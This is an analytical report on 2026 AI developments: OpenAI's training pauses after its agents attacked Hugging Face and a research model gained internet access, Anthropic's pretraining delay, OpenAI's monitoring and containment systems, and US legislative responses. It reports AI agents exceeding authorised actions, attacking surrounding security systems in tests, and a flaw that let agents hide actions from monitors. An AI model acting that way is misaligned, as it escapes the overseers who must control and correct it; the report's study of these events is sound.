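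OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after it had paused part of the work on it (OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026)). A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration of its plans to delay the release, but Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that the original timing was unclear, so the length of the delay is not publicly known. OpenAI had restarted its largest run six days before the release, but that run was for future versions of Astra, so the short gap does not mean that the company rushed the model it released.

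In August, Mia Glaese, who leads OpenAI's safety and alignment research, said "We are very far from everything running back to normal", Forkast reported. On 1 September, OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental training runs.

### The September incident and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 20 September, 23 days after the largest run restarted, one of OpenAI's research models gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped the affected run. By 25 September it had also said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models. This pause, its broadest of the year, lasted between 6 and 11 days.

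During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company says it fixed. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked (The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026)). It announced the restart 22 days later, so outsiders could not comment on the new safeguards before training began again.

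On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. KTVU reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised the safety concerns.

Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called the original Astra its most aligned model to date. OpenAI had adapted the hardest ExploitGym tasks to test whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attempted such an attack in 56 per cent of the tests, and the original Astra never did. The published evidence does not show whether the newer version behaved worse or OpenAI judged similar behaviour more strictly after 20 September.

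If the newspaper was right about the October date, this is better evidence of a changed decision than the delay to the original Astra, because we know roughly when OpenAI had planned to release the model. The date moved by at least several weeks. But the reported reason was a test result, and the incident eight days earlier may have affected only how seriously managers took that result.

### What the developers spent on safety

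OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. It monitors Astra whenever the model uses tools. Small detectors check the model's internal activity as it produces each token and pass anything suspicious to larger automated systems, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. If a serious alert reaches the safety, security and research teams, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

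OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. It has not said what share of its work it monitors, so the figure does not show how much of its total computing power goes to safety. The monitoring should be harder to neglect than the 20 per cent that OpenAI promised its superalignment team in 2023, because it is a condition of running the work.

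Anthropic reported moving more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running trained models) to projects that include alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). This is probably a bigger sacrifice for the company than hiring 100 new safety researchers would be, because it also slows the work those employees left. How much it slows that work depends on the size of the teams and how long the transfers last.

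The developers have said less about how many flaws they fixed. OpenAI did not say how many its agents found in September, but it identified one in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites and programs use. Brotli's maintainers have since released corrected versions. OpenAI also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, which gives some idea of how much past activity it had to review.

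Three outside investigators, from METR and Redwood, had unusual access to OpenAI but limited time, spending six days in its offices between 29 July and 16 August. They received about 1,300 full transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. Because the transcripts were so long, the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them, and warned that these agents were often unreliable. OpenAI chose the period they could investigate and could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators did not check the claims in OpenAI's own account.

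On 22 October METR and Redwood published the results of a separate pilot review from earlier in the year. The review found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had since patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. OpenAI had resumed training its most capable models three weeks before the results were published.

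### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of text and other data. Amodei said Anthropic needed the time mainly to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. The company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report reprinted by WPXI.

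In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and argues for slowing down instead. For this one model, though, slowing down differs little from pausing, because Anthropic has stopped work on a stage of training until the company meets a condition, and only Anthropic can judge whether it has.

Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before a new model can help to build its successors, which gives the company time to find problems in a model before it can affect the next one. A few weeks earlier, after reviewing internal data and interviewing staff, METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. METR thought that help from AI explained much of the speedup. If Anthropic built a stronger internal model every ten weeks, the wait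 would take up a fifth of the time before each model's replacement arrived.

Anthropic may also have put the general release of new frontier models on hold, but this is less certain. The essay's passage about the delay concerns only pretraining, and the Associated Press doesn't mention a hold on releases. Rojas reports that Anthropic's existing models remain available.

Amodei said that no safety or security incident had caused the delay, nor any credible concern that one had occurred. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a LessWrong post, reproduces his statement. The claim is plausible if taken literally, because other companies, journalists or independent researchers had revealed several of the year's breaches, and Anthropic could not have counted on keeping a new one secret. A false denial would also have been a serious risk for a company that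 had gone public 11 days earlier.

But Amodei's denial is narrower than it may sound. It excludes a particular incident as the trigger, not the summer's breaches as the reason Anthropic raised its standards. The company's position had changed considerably during the year:

- In February it dropped its pledge to pause training if it lacked adequate safeguards.
- In August, the day after OpenAI announced its pause, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's claim that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one.
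- On 31 August Anthropic disclosed that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. If those weeks had already passed, the pause was under way when the company made its claim to Axios.
- In September Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down.
- In November Anthropic delayed its own next model without waiting for its rivals to do the same.

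The breaches, including Claude's, probably influenced Anthropic's decision to demand more of its next model. They exposed weaknesses in how models behave and how companies contain them, and Anthropic gave alignment and security as the reasons for the delay. The announcement was not a quick reaction, since it came 132 days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Its date probably depended on when the next model was due to start training.

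Other events may have contributed to the delay. METR's finding about Anthropic's pace gave the company a more recent reason for caution. OpenAI's troubles may also have made it easier for Anthropic to wait, since a developer can justify longer testing when its rival is slower, as in the worked example of a launch date. Anthropic knew in November that its main rival had shelved a model and interrupted its training. A practical obstacle, such as a shortage of chips, may also have played a part. Outsiders cannot rule this out, because Anthropic had not published the November start date before it announced the delay.

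Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, the delay would use up almost half its lead. Anthropic's pace has also increased. If METR's estimate is right, the company gives up about as much progress in six weeks as it would have in twelve weeks a year earlier.

### The same shock, different responses

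OpenAI caused the first public breach and stopped the most work. This is what we would expect if an accident affects the company responsible more than its competitors. But the comparison is imperfect because Anthropic, Meta and Google each had a breach of their own. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, also cited safety and security when he confirmed the delay to Muse in September. Meta has not published the original release date, so we cannot tell how long the delay was or which breach mattered more.

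Anthropic and Google are a better comparison because each reported that its model had hacked three organisations during security tests. Anthropic halted evaluations, paused some training and later delayed its next model. Google announced no comparable pause. It released Gemini 3.8 Flash on 2 September, disclosed its breaches 16 days later, and announced its new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, 12 days after that. Google did show some caution by limiting initial access to Argon.

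A breach alone therefore does not explain why a developer pauses. The companies' earlier promises may matter more. OpenAI had written rules for what to do when a model might be Critical, and Anthropic had built its reputation with staff and customers on safety. Google may also have paused work privately, or considered its breaches less serious. In two of the three cases Gemini found passwords and other credentials in a public repository, and in the third it guessed passwords. These breaches were very different from the coordinated attack on Hugging Face by hundreds of agents, though not obviously different from what happened at Anthropic.

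### Are the pauses publicity?

The pauses may be partly marketing, since a developer that stops work because its model may be too dangerous also tells customers how capable the model is. OpenAI announced its two-week pause only after the pause had apparently ended, called it evidence that the company was "pacing model development", and released Astra 16 days later. Altman told TIME magazine that "getting AI safety right is more important than any company's momentum", according to Forkast. Axios observed that OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing some releases but that neither was stopping, and called "pacing" a more anodyne term. Anthropic's delay did not alarm investors, and its shares rose almost 16 per cent on the day of the announcement.

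Defenders reply that the developers gave up something real. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley argued that Anthropic's announcement was more than a delay, because the company had also made other sacrifices, such as moving researchers to safety work. OpenAI said its new security measures had caused great cost and delays to its research. It published no figure, but a company would very likely lose valuable work if it halted training, testing and tool use with its best models for even six days.

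A pause can hurt a developer commercially and still be good publicity, so neither argument excludes the other. Decisions that made the developer look bad are better evidence of sincerity. By pausing in September, OpenAI admitted that its August safeguards had not prevented another incident. A newspaper revealed that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and customers learned that it could not yet control its newest model well enough to sell it. Anthropic's sincerity is harder to judge because its delay has not ended. If it starts pretraining in January without showing what it improved, outsiders will have only its word that the six weeks made the model safer.

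## Government responses to the 2026 incidents

OpenAI stopped some of its work within days of learning that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Governments moved more slowly, and much of what they completed between July and December 2026 had begun before the attack became public. Illinois enacted SB 315, the state law with the most demanding requirements for developers, ten days before Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. Most of the measures that governments began after the disclosure are not binding.

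The table counts days from 21 July, when OpenAI said that its agents were responsible.

| Measure | Date in 2026 | Days from OpenAI's disclosure | Under way before? | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois's SB 315 | Signed 6 July | −15 | Yes | Frontier developers |
| White House clearinghouse for software flaws | Announced 14 July | −7 | Yes | Nobody |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed 9 September | 50 | Yes | A state agency and AI auditors |
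| US-China incident channel | Announced 25 September | 66 | Not publicly known | Nobody |
| White House Accord | Signed 29 September | 70 | Partly | Nobody |
| FTC probe | Confirmed 30 September | 71 | Yes, according to Axios | Nobody, though the FTC can demand information |

### Measures that were already under way

Illinois requires outside audits of AI developers, in addition to transparency and reporting rules like those California and New York already had, according to Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy*. New York passed its law, the RAISE Act, in 2025, but it takes effect on 1 January 2027, so people may later mistake it for a response to the attack.

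The White House was also working on AI policy before OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Financial Times report of 1 July that officials were in advanced talks with developers about voluntary standards for new models. The clearinghouse, which the White House named Gold Eagle, carried out part of Trump's June order on AI and cybersecurity. On 17 July, Bloomberg reported that the administration was considering an independent regulator for AI models, based on FINRA, the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves.

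The FTC's investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers began before OpenAI disclosed the attack, according to Axios. The attack therefore cannot have prompted the investigation, though it may have changed the investigators' questions. The investigation's timing is the most misleading of the government responses because an official confirmed the probe to Reuters on 30 September, after the summer's breaches.

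By contrast, the EU's omnibus postponed some duties under the AI Act. It had already been settled in May and came into force six days after OpenAI's disclosure.

### California's two auditing laws

California's SB 813 and AB 1405, which both concern outside auditors of AI systems, offer a rare chance to compare a law's text before and after a shock. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, creates a class of approved auditors called independent verification organisations. AB 1405, by Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, sets up a state register of AI auditors.

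The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for a hearing on 1 July, describes the June version of the bill. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) contains the final text.

| | Version of 16 June | Law signed on 9 September |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the scheme | A new seven-member AI Standards and Safety Commission | The existing Government Operations Agency |
| Deadline | Commission in place by 1 July 2027 | Rules for approving auditors ready by 1 January 2028 |
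| Standards | The commission writes a minimum standard and a more demanding safety standard for AI systems | The agency writes criteria for choosing auditors |
| Developers' duties | No general duty to have an audit | An express statement that no developer has to have one |

The bill therefore became weaker over the summer, although the case for it had grown stronger. Technology trade associations had opposed the June version, and McNerney may have given up the commission to get the bill passed. The Senate had approved an earlier version by 31 to 7, and on 30 August it accepted the final one by 37 to 0. The breaches may have won over some of the seven opponents, but the weaker terms could have done that too.

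An even earlier version would have given developers some legal protection in return for an audit. According to the successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the person suing proved otherwise. Legislators dropped that presumption before the summer. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but does not decide the case.

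AB 1405 at first looks like a better example of a bill that the attack revived. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) shows that its main idea, enrolling auditors with the Government Operations Agency, was more than a year old. A copy of LegiScan's *CA AB1405* (2025) from 28 July 2026 still dated the bill to August 2025, which suggests that it had not advanced for eleven months. The governor signed it six weeks later.

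But the June version of SB 813 would have taken effect only if AB 1405 also became law, so legislators were already planning to pass both. The end of California's two-year legislative session on 31 August explains the rush at least as well as the attack does, because any bill not passed by then would have died. The content of AB 1405 seems to have changed little since March. AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*, a machine-written summary of the March version, already mentions a ban on conflicts of interest and a system for reporting misconduct. CIO Dive describes the signed law as a registry with standards for auditors' independence, transparency and integrity.

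### What began afterwards

Early pressure came from employees of AI companies, who issued a letter on 28 July, seven days after OpenAI's disclosure. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and wrote that AI could "kill us all in a decade" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026).

On 12 September, 53 days after the disclosure, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gave two reasons for slowing down, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked targets outside their task. He warned that within six to twelve months, more capable agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He proposed that

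- developers give outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees,
- developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where competition law stands in the way, and
- democratic governments seek an agreement with China while keeping advanced chips from it.

Amodei and Anthropic had held much of this position before the attack, though it gave him a vivid example. In June Anthropic had written that slowing AI development would "likely be a good thing" if it could be done effectively, as Mint's *Anthropic warns humans could lose control of AI* reported. In an essay the same month, Amodei had called for compulsory outside testing and a power to block or withdraw unsafe models, modelled on American aviation regulation. The permanent evaluators are more likely to be a new addition, since several of the summer's breaches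 had happened during testing, before any model reached an outside auditor.

Thirteen days after Amodei's essay, the United States announced a channel through which U.S. and Chinese officials would report AI incidents to each other. The two governments also agreed to further talks on AI. Amodei later applauded the channel, but he probably had little influence on its timing, since the announcement followed President Xi's state visit. The Bletchley summit similarly set the date of several measures in 2023. China's initial reaction to the essay had been hostile. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the state-run Global Times, which called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development.

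Four days after the announcement, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, internal and external auditors to assess safety, and a board committee to oversee the work. Trump called the accord morally binding, but no court can enforce it and companies face no penalty for ignoring it. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes that the accord allowed for later regulation, although Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself.

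The attack probably helped bring about the accord, since Trump had ridiculed the industry's calls for regulation only 15 days earlier. But the June order was already voluntary, and the talks on standards had been under way for nearly three months. The accord extended this voluntary approach from cyber tests to the companies' own management.

The EU's requests for information and Australia's inquiry also came after the incidents. Neither limits what a developer may train or release. However, the European Commission can now fine a developer of general-purpose models that refuses to answer a formal request under the AI Act or gives false information in response.

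### Why Congress passed nothing

Members of Congress introduced bills almost immediately. Senator Mark Warner's bill on testing models before deployment appeared on 21 July, the day OpenAI came forward, so his staff must have written it earlier. Two days later Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of advanced systems to keep a way to shut them down and let the secretary of homeland security order a shutdown.

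The FRONTIER Act followed the same day. Its text came from the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had published on 4 June. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the draft required audits of the largest developers twice a year, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. It also barred states for three years from regulating how developers build models, a provision known as preemption. Obernolte and Trahan then divided the draft so that each part could go to the right committee. The safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, under which the commerce secretary could suspend a company's AI development in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk".

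Eleven other bills from the draft cleared the House Science Committee in July. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow" and hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote on a combined bill in December. On 4 December, AP reported that there was still no consensus on what a final law should contain.

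Kingdon's framework explains much of this. The problem stream was ready because the attack was sudden, had an identifiable victim and involved several of the best-known companies. In a September AP-NORC poll, 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing too fast. There were also proposals available, some of which their sponsors had worked on before the attack.

Political conditions in Washington did not favor new restrictions on AI. Trump had opposed restrictions since before the incidents. In December 2025 he ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws and consider withholding money from states that had them, according to *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026). On 14 September 2026 he called the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax". The day before, House Speaker Mike Johnson had said that Congress could not rush AI legislation.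 The House then had one week of work left before its election break.

Trump resisted a standing set of rules, but he did not object to every kind of control. His administration had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June. Executive action let him do this without standing rules. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) argues that such improvised measures are less transparent and less stable than statutes.

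The president's opposition does not fully explain why no federal law passed, because Congress never sent him a bill to veto. The proposals were less ready to become law than one might expect from their number. Some would require audits, others a shutdown mechanism or a ban, and supporters of the same safety rules disagreed about whether a federal law should preempt state laws such as those of California, New York and Illinois. Such disagreement is one of the usual reasons policy windows close. Under a friendlier president, a law might have passed by December, but Congress would first have had to settle the question of preemption.

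### The November elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, 105 days after OpenAI's disclosure, and take control in January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they will hold at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. In Kingdon's terms, this is a scheduled change in the politics stream.

AI was one factor in the election result. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reported an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. But the poll is weak evidence of a mandate for rules on frontier models, because the question combined two issues. Many people object to data centres because of their electricity bills and have no opinion about rogue agents. Voters also approved more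 than 40 local or state measures to restrict data centres.

The new majority can schedule hearings, demand documents and choose which bills reach the floor, but it cannot pass a law alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, four more than the Democrats have. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so if every member voted, Democrats would need 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. The election opened an agenda window for January, but a decision window still depends on Republicans or on Trump.

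Some Republicans are willing to regulate AI. Before the election, the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, was negotiating a bill with Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. They wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models and companies to be able to appeal to a federal court, according to a Reuters report quoted in Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026). In November, members of both parties also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House. It plans to investigate quickly when an AI system malfunctions and advise Congress on a response, so Congress may be better prepared for the next incident.

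The election has already affected one bill. Politico reported that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte. Her new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and would add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help to build new models. Some incoming Democratic committee leaders are lobbying against a special House panel on AI because it would take work away from their committees. States may act first, since Democrats also gained six governorships.

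### A speed limit, a ban or national standards

Amodei's second essay, of 30 November, sets out five principles for legislation, which Common Dreams summarised.

| Principle | What a law would require | Earlier history |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Developers assess advanced models before training them or using them internally | Anthropic had long supported assessments of released models |
| Testing and auditing | Independent tests, with a government power to block unsafe models | In Amodei's June essay |
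| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders work inside each company with access like an employee's | In his September essay |
| Speed limit | A new model waits 60 to 90 days before it helps to build its successor | Anthropic has a 14-day wait of its own |
| Pacing | Developers meet safety thresholds before going further | A general aim in September |

The fourth principle addresses recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human involvement. The wait has the same purpose as Anthropic's own 14-day rule, but a qualified agency could extend it, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

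Suppose a developer finishes a new model every ten weeks. With a 60-day wait, the developer could use each model for only 10 days to help build its successor, and with a 90-day wait, not at all. But it could still use the model before that one, which would have finished its wait. The rule would keep AI assistance about one generation behind without ending it. This supports the objection by Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI that nothing in the essay would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating".

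Other critics doubted that the rules would work. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argued that nobody knows how to judge a model's future dangers reliably, so official approval could make a dangerous company look safe. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi supported much of the plan but thought a determined developer could meet the risk-report requirement without revealing much. thezvi also found that companies were giving embedded evaluators less than full access, partly to protect trade secrets.

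Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI judged Anthropic by its lobbying, saying it had supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October that would have overridden some state laws and limited the government's power to block models. In his essay, Amodei takes nearly the opposite position. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he does not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. Anthropic can answer Bullock only by supporting a bill with those terms.

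On 3 September, 44 days after OpenAI's disclosure, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until Congress had passed comprehensive rules. They think slowing development is not enough, and Sanders compared it to easing off the accelerator while driving towards a cliff.

The bill would be hard to apply because its definition of superintelligence is open to interpretation. A summary describes superintelligence as systems that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", or that could dominate humans. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described GPT-6 Astra as the start of an era in which AI equals people in most fields. The ban could therefore cover a product already on sale if read broadly, while a narrow reading would require inspectors to recognise a forbidden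 system before anyone had finished training it. The 2023 letter's threshold, "more powerful than GPT-4", raised the same problem. Amodei rejects a halt for other reasons. He believes that authoritarian states would go ahead, that people would lose large benefits, and that developers can build AI safely.

OpenAI had made its own appeal on 9 September, when Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, asked Congress to pass compulsory national rules before it adjourned. He wanted the rules to include common tests, independent assessment, stronger security and incident reports, and to apply only to the few companies at the frontier. His title uses Kingdon's term "policy window", but he describes a window that closes as AI outgrows the institutions meant to govern it, which is closer to the slow closing that Stix and Maas had in mind.

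News reports called this a reversal, which was partly true. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* notes that OpenAI had previously lobbied against some of the four California bills it now endorsed. Lehane attributed the change to a recent jump in capabilities. But the endorsement came too late to affect the votes. The legislature had already passed all four bills, and the governor signed two of them that same day.

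The broader strategy also predated the attack. On 15 July, the day before Hugging Face's disclosure, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) presented the laws of California, New York and Illinois as a basis for a national standard. The attack probably had more effect on OpenAI's new request that companies notify anyone whose security their models had breached without permission. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (The Next Web, 2026) observed that OpenAI was asking for a duty to report the kind of problem it had just had.

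### Regulatory capture, queues and China

Opponents of regulation also had their arguments ready. In October 2025, David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture, in which an industry's leading companies gain control of the rules and use them against competitors (Albergotti, 2025, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*). After the attack, Sacks made the same charge against the new proposals.

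The charge has some basis. The Next Web pointed out that a rich developer already does the things on OpenAI's list, while a smaller one would have to build a department to comply. Limiting the rules to frontier companies, as Lehane proposes, protects start-ups that never approach the frontier, but not those trying to reach it. Amodei's refusal to trade regulation for protection from lawsuits is a better reply, because that protection is what an incumbent would most want. California's new law also offers a partial safeguard, since approved auditors can charge the companies they assess but their payment cannot depend on the result.

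Sacks also predicts that a FINRA for AI would delay releases. In August he called it a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers wait for their licences. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes his warning that models would be held up waiting for tests and that aviation and drug regulators take years to approve new products. This is a serious objection to any rule that requires approval before release, including Amodei's second principle, unless Congress sets deadlines and pays for enough testers. It does not apply to the 60 to 90 day wait, which restricts a developer's internal use of a model but not when the developer can sell it.

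After the election, Sacks added that officials would use approvals to censor what models can say. The leading proposals AP lists cover safety standards, independent evaluation, incident reports, transparency and shutdown, but not disinformation. Sacks fears how a future government might use the power to block a model, so supporters could respond by writing narrow grounds for blocking and a right of appeal into the law.

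In a post on 13 September, reprinted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), Sacks told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down. He wrote that their companies were the frontier and needed nobody's permission. Anthropic's six-week delay in November showed that a single company could slow down without permission. Amodei answers that nobody should rely on large technology companies to regulate themselves, and that some agreements between competitors may be illegal without government support.

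The argument about China depends on the size of the American lead. In June, before the attack, Sacks put it at six to nine months, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. A single 90-day regulatory delay would use up a third to a half of that lead, and repeated delays could use up all of it. Amodei's wait would set American developers back less than 90 days per model, because people and older models would keep working. Marcus, in *An open letter to David Sacks*, accepts that China is catching up but denies that American regulation is the cause, and would prefer to try cooperation. Amodei wants to protect the lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips, so his answer to Sacks depends on how well those restrictions are enforced.

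## War, politics and financial markets

Some of the shocks that affected AI developers in 2026 began largely outside the industry, with a dispute over military contracts, a war with Iran and a fall in share prices. On the evidence so far, these shocks affected who could use AI models and the cost of financing them more clearly than they affected launch dates.

### The Pentagon's ultimatum and Anthropic's dropped pledge

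On Tuesday 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Dario Amodei to roll back Anthropic's limits on military use of Claude or risk losing a $200 million Pentagon contract. The same day, Anthropic published the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risks, and dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. NDTV put both events in one headline, *Anthropic Drops Its Core Safety Pledge Amid Deadline Threat From US Government*. A source told CNN, in a report KRDO carried, that the two events were "separate and unrelated".

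Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company will keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, for example, but it no longer promises to meet the industry-wide standards alone. It promises to delay a model in only two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, roughly those that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one.

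- If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will wait until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk. It can stop waiting if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

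Anthropic's stated reason is a collective action problem, in which the least careful companies would set the pace if one developer paused while others carried on. Anthropic concedes in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it was not claiming to react to a particular rival's launch. In a post published with the policy, Anthropic (2026) added that its tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that the US government had come to put competitiveness ahead of safety, and that a single company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards.

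*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on LessWrong, describes the change as abandoning earlier commitments and asks how much Anthropic had benefited from people believing in them. It quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying he would feel betrayed if he had ever had faith in the policy. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release dangerous models and that other companies will use the change as an excuse. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, partly because the old policy had an exception for cases where competitors had weaker safeguards. On balance, they prefer an honest policy to a pledge the company would not keep.

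The Pentagon's ultimatum is very unlikely to have caused Anthropic's policy change, because nobody could have written the new policy and the long risk report that came with it in a day. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, said in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he had been pushing for the change for about a year, and TIME reported that the company had decided on it "in recent months". These dates do not rule out an influence from the wider dispute, which had also lasted for months.

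The policy's content is better evidence against that influence. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop two contractual limits, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The new policy made neither change, and Anthropic continued to refuse both. Ten months earlier, OpenAI had added an exception to its own rules for when rivals are less careful, and it had faced no such ultimatum.

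Karnofsky had an interest in defending the policy, but parts of his account are unflattering to Anthropic. He wrote that the old rules had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, because admitting them could have forced a damaging pause. He did not think the company had made unreasonable judgements.

Competition therefore explains why Anthropic dropped the pledge better than the Pentagon dispute does, and it was a steady pressure rather than a sudden event. The dispute could at most have affected which day Anthropic chose, and no earlier planned date is public. Nine months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic still delayed the pretraining of its next model.

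### The supply chain designation

| Date in 2026 | Step in the dispute |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic the ultimatum |
| 27 February | Trump tells federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products; Hegseth calls the company a supply chain risk |
| 3 March | Hegseth makes formal determinations under two laws |
| 26 March | Judge Rita Lin, in California, temporarily blocks the measures before her |
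| 27 August | Lin rules for Anthropic on the designation under one law |
| 25 September | An appeals court in Washington, D.C., upholds the designation under the other, by 2 to 1 |
| 18 November | The government urges the full appeals court not to rehear the case |

The designation was much harsher than cancelling a contract. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026), the government had historically reserved this label for foreign adversaries, and Hegseth's designation required military contractors to cut commercial ties with Anthropic.

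Lin found that the government had used security as a pretext to punish Anthropic for criticising it in public. An internal Pentagon memo had cited the company's dealings with the press as a reason to raise its risk level. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that days before the designation, Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply its technology, which makes little sense if he thought the company was a saboteur.

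The appeals court did not dispute Lin's conclusions about motive. It read the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, as applying even when a supplier has no bad motive. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority thought it reasonable to fear that Claude might refuse a task during a military operation and that people might die as a result. The dissenting judge thought this law also required malicious intent.

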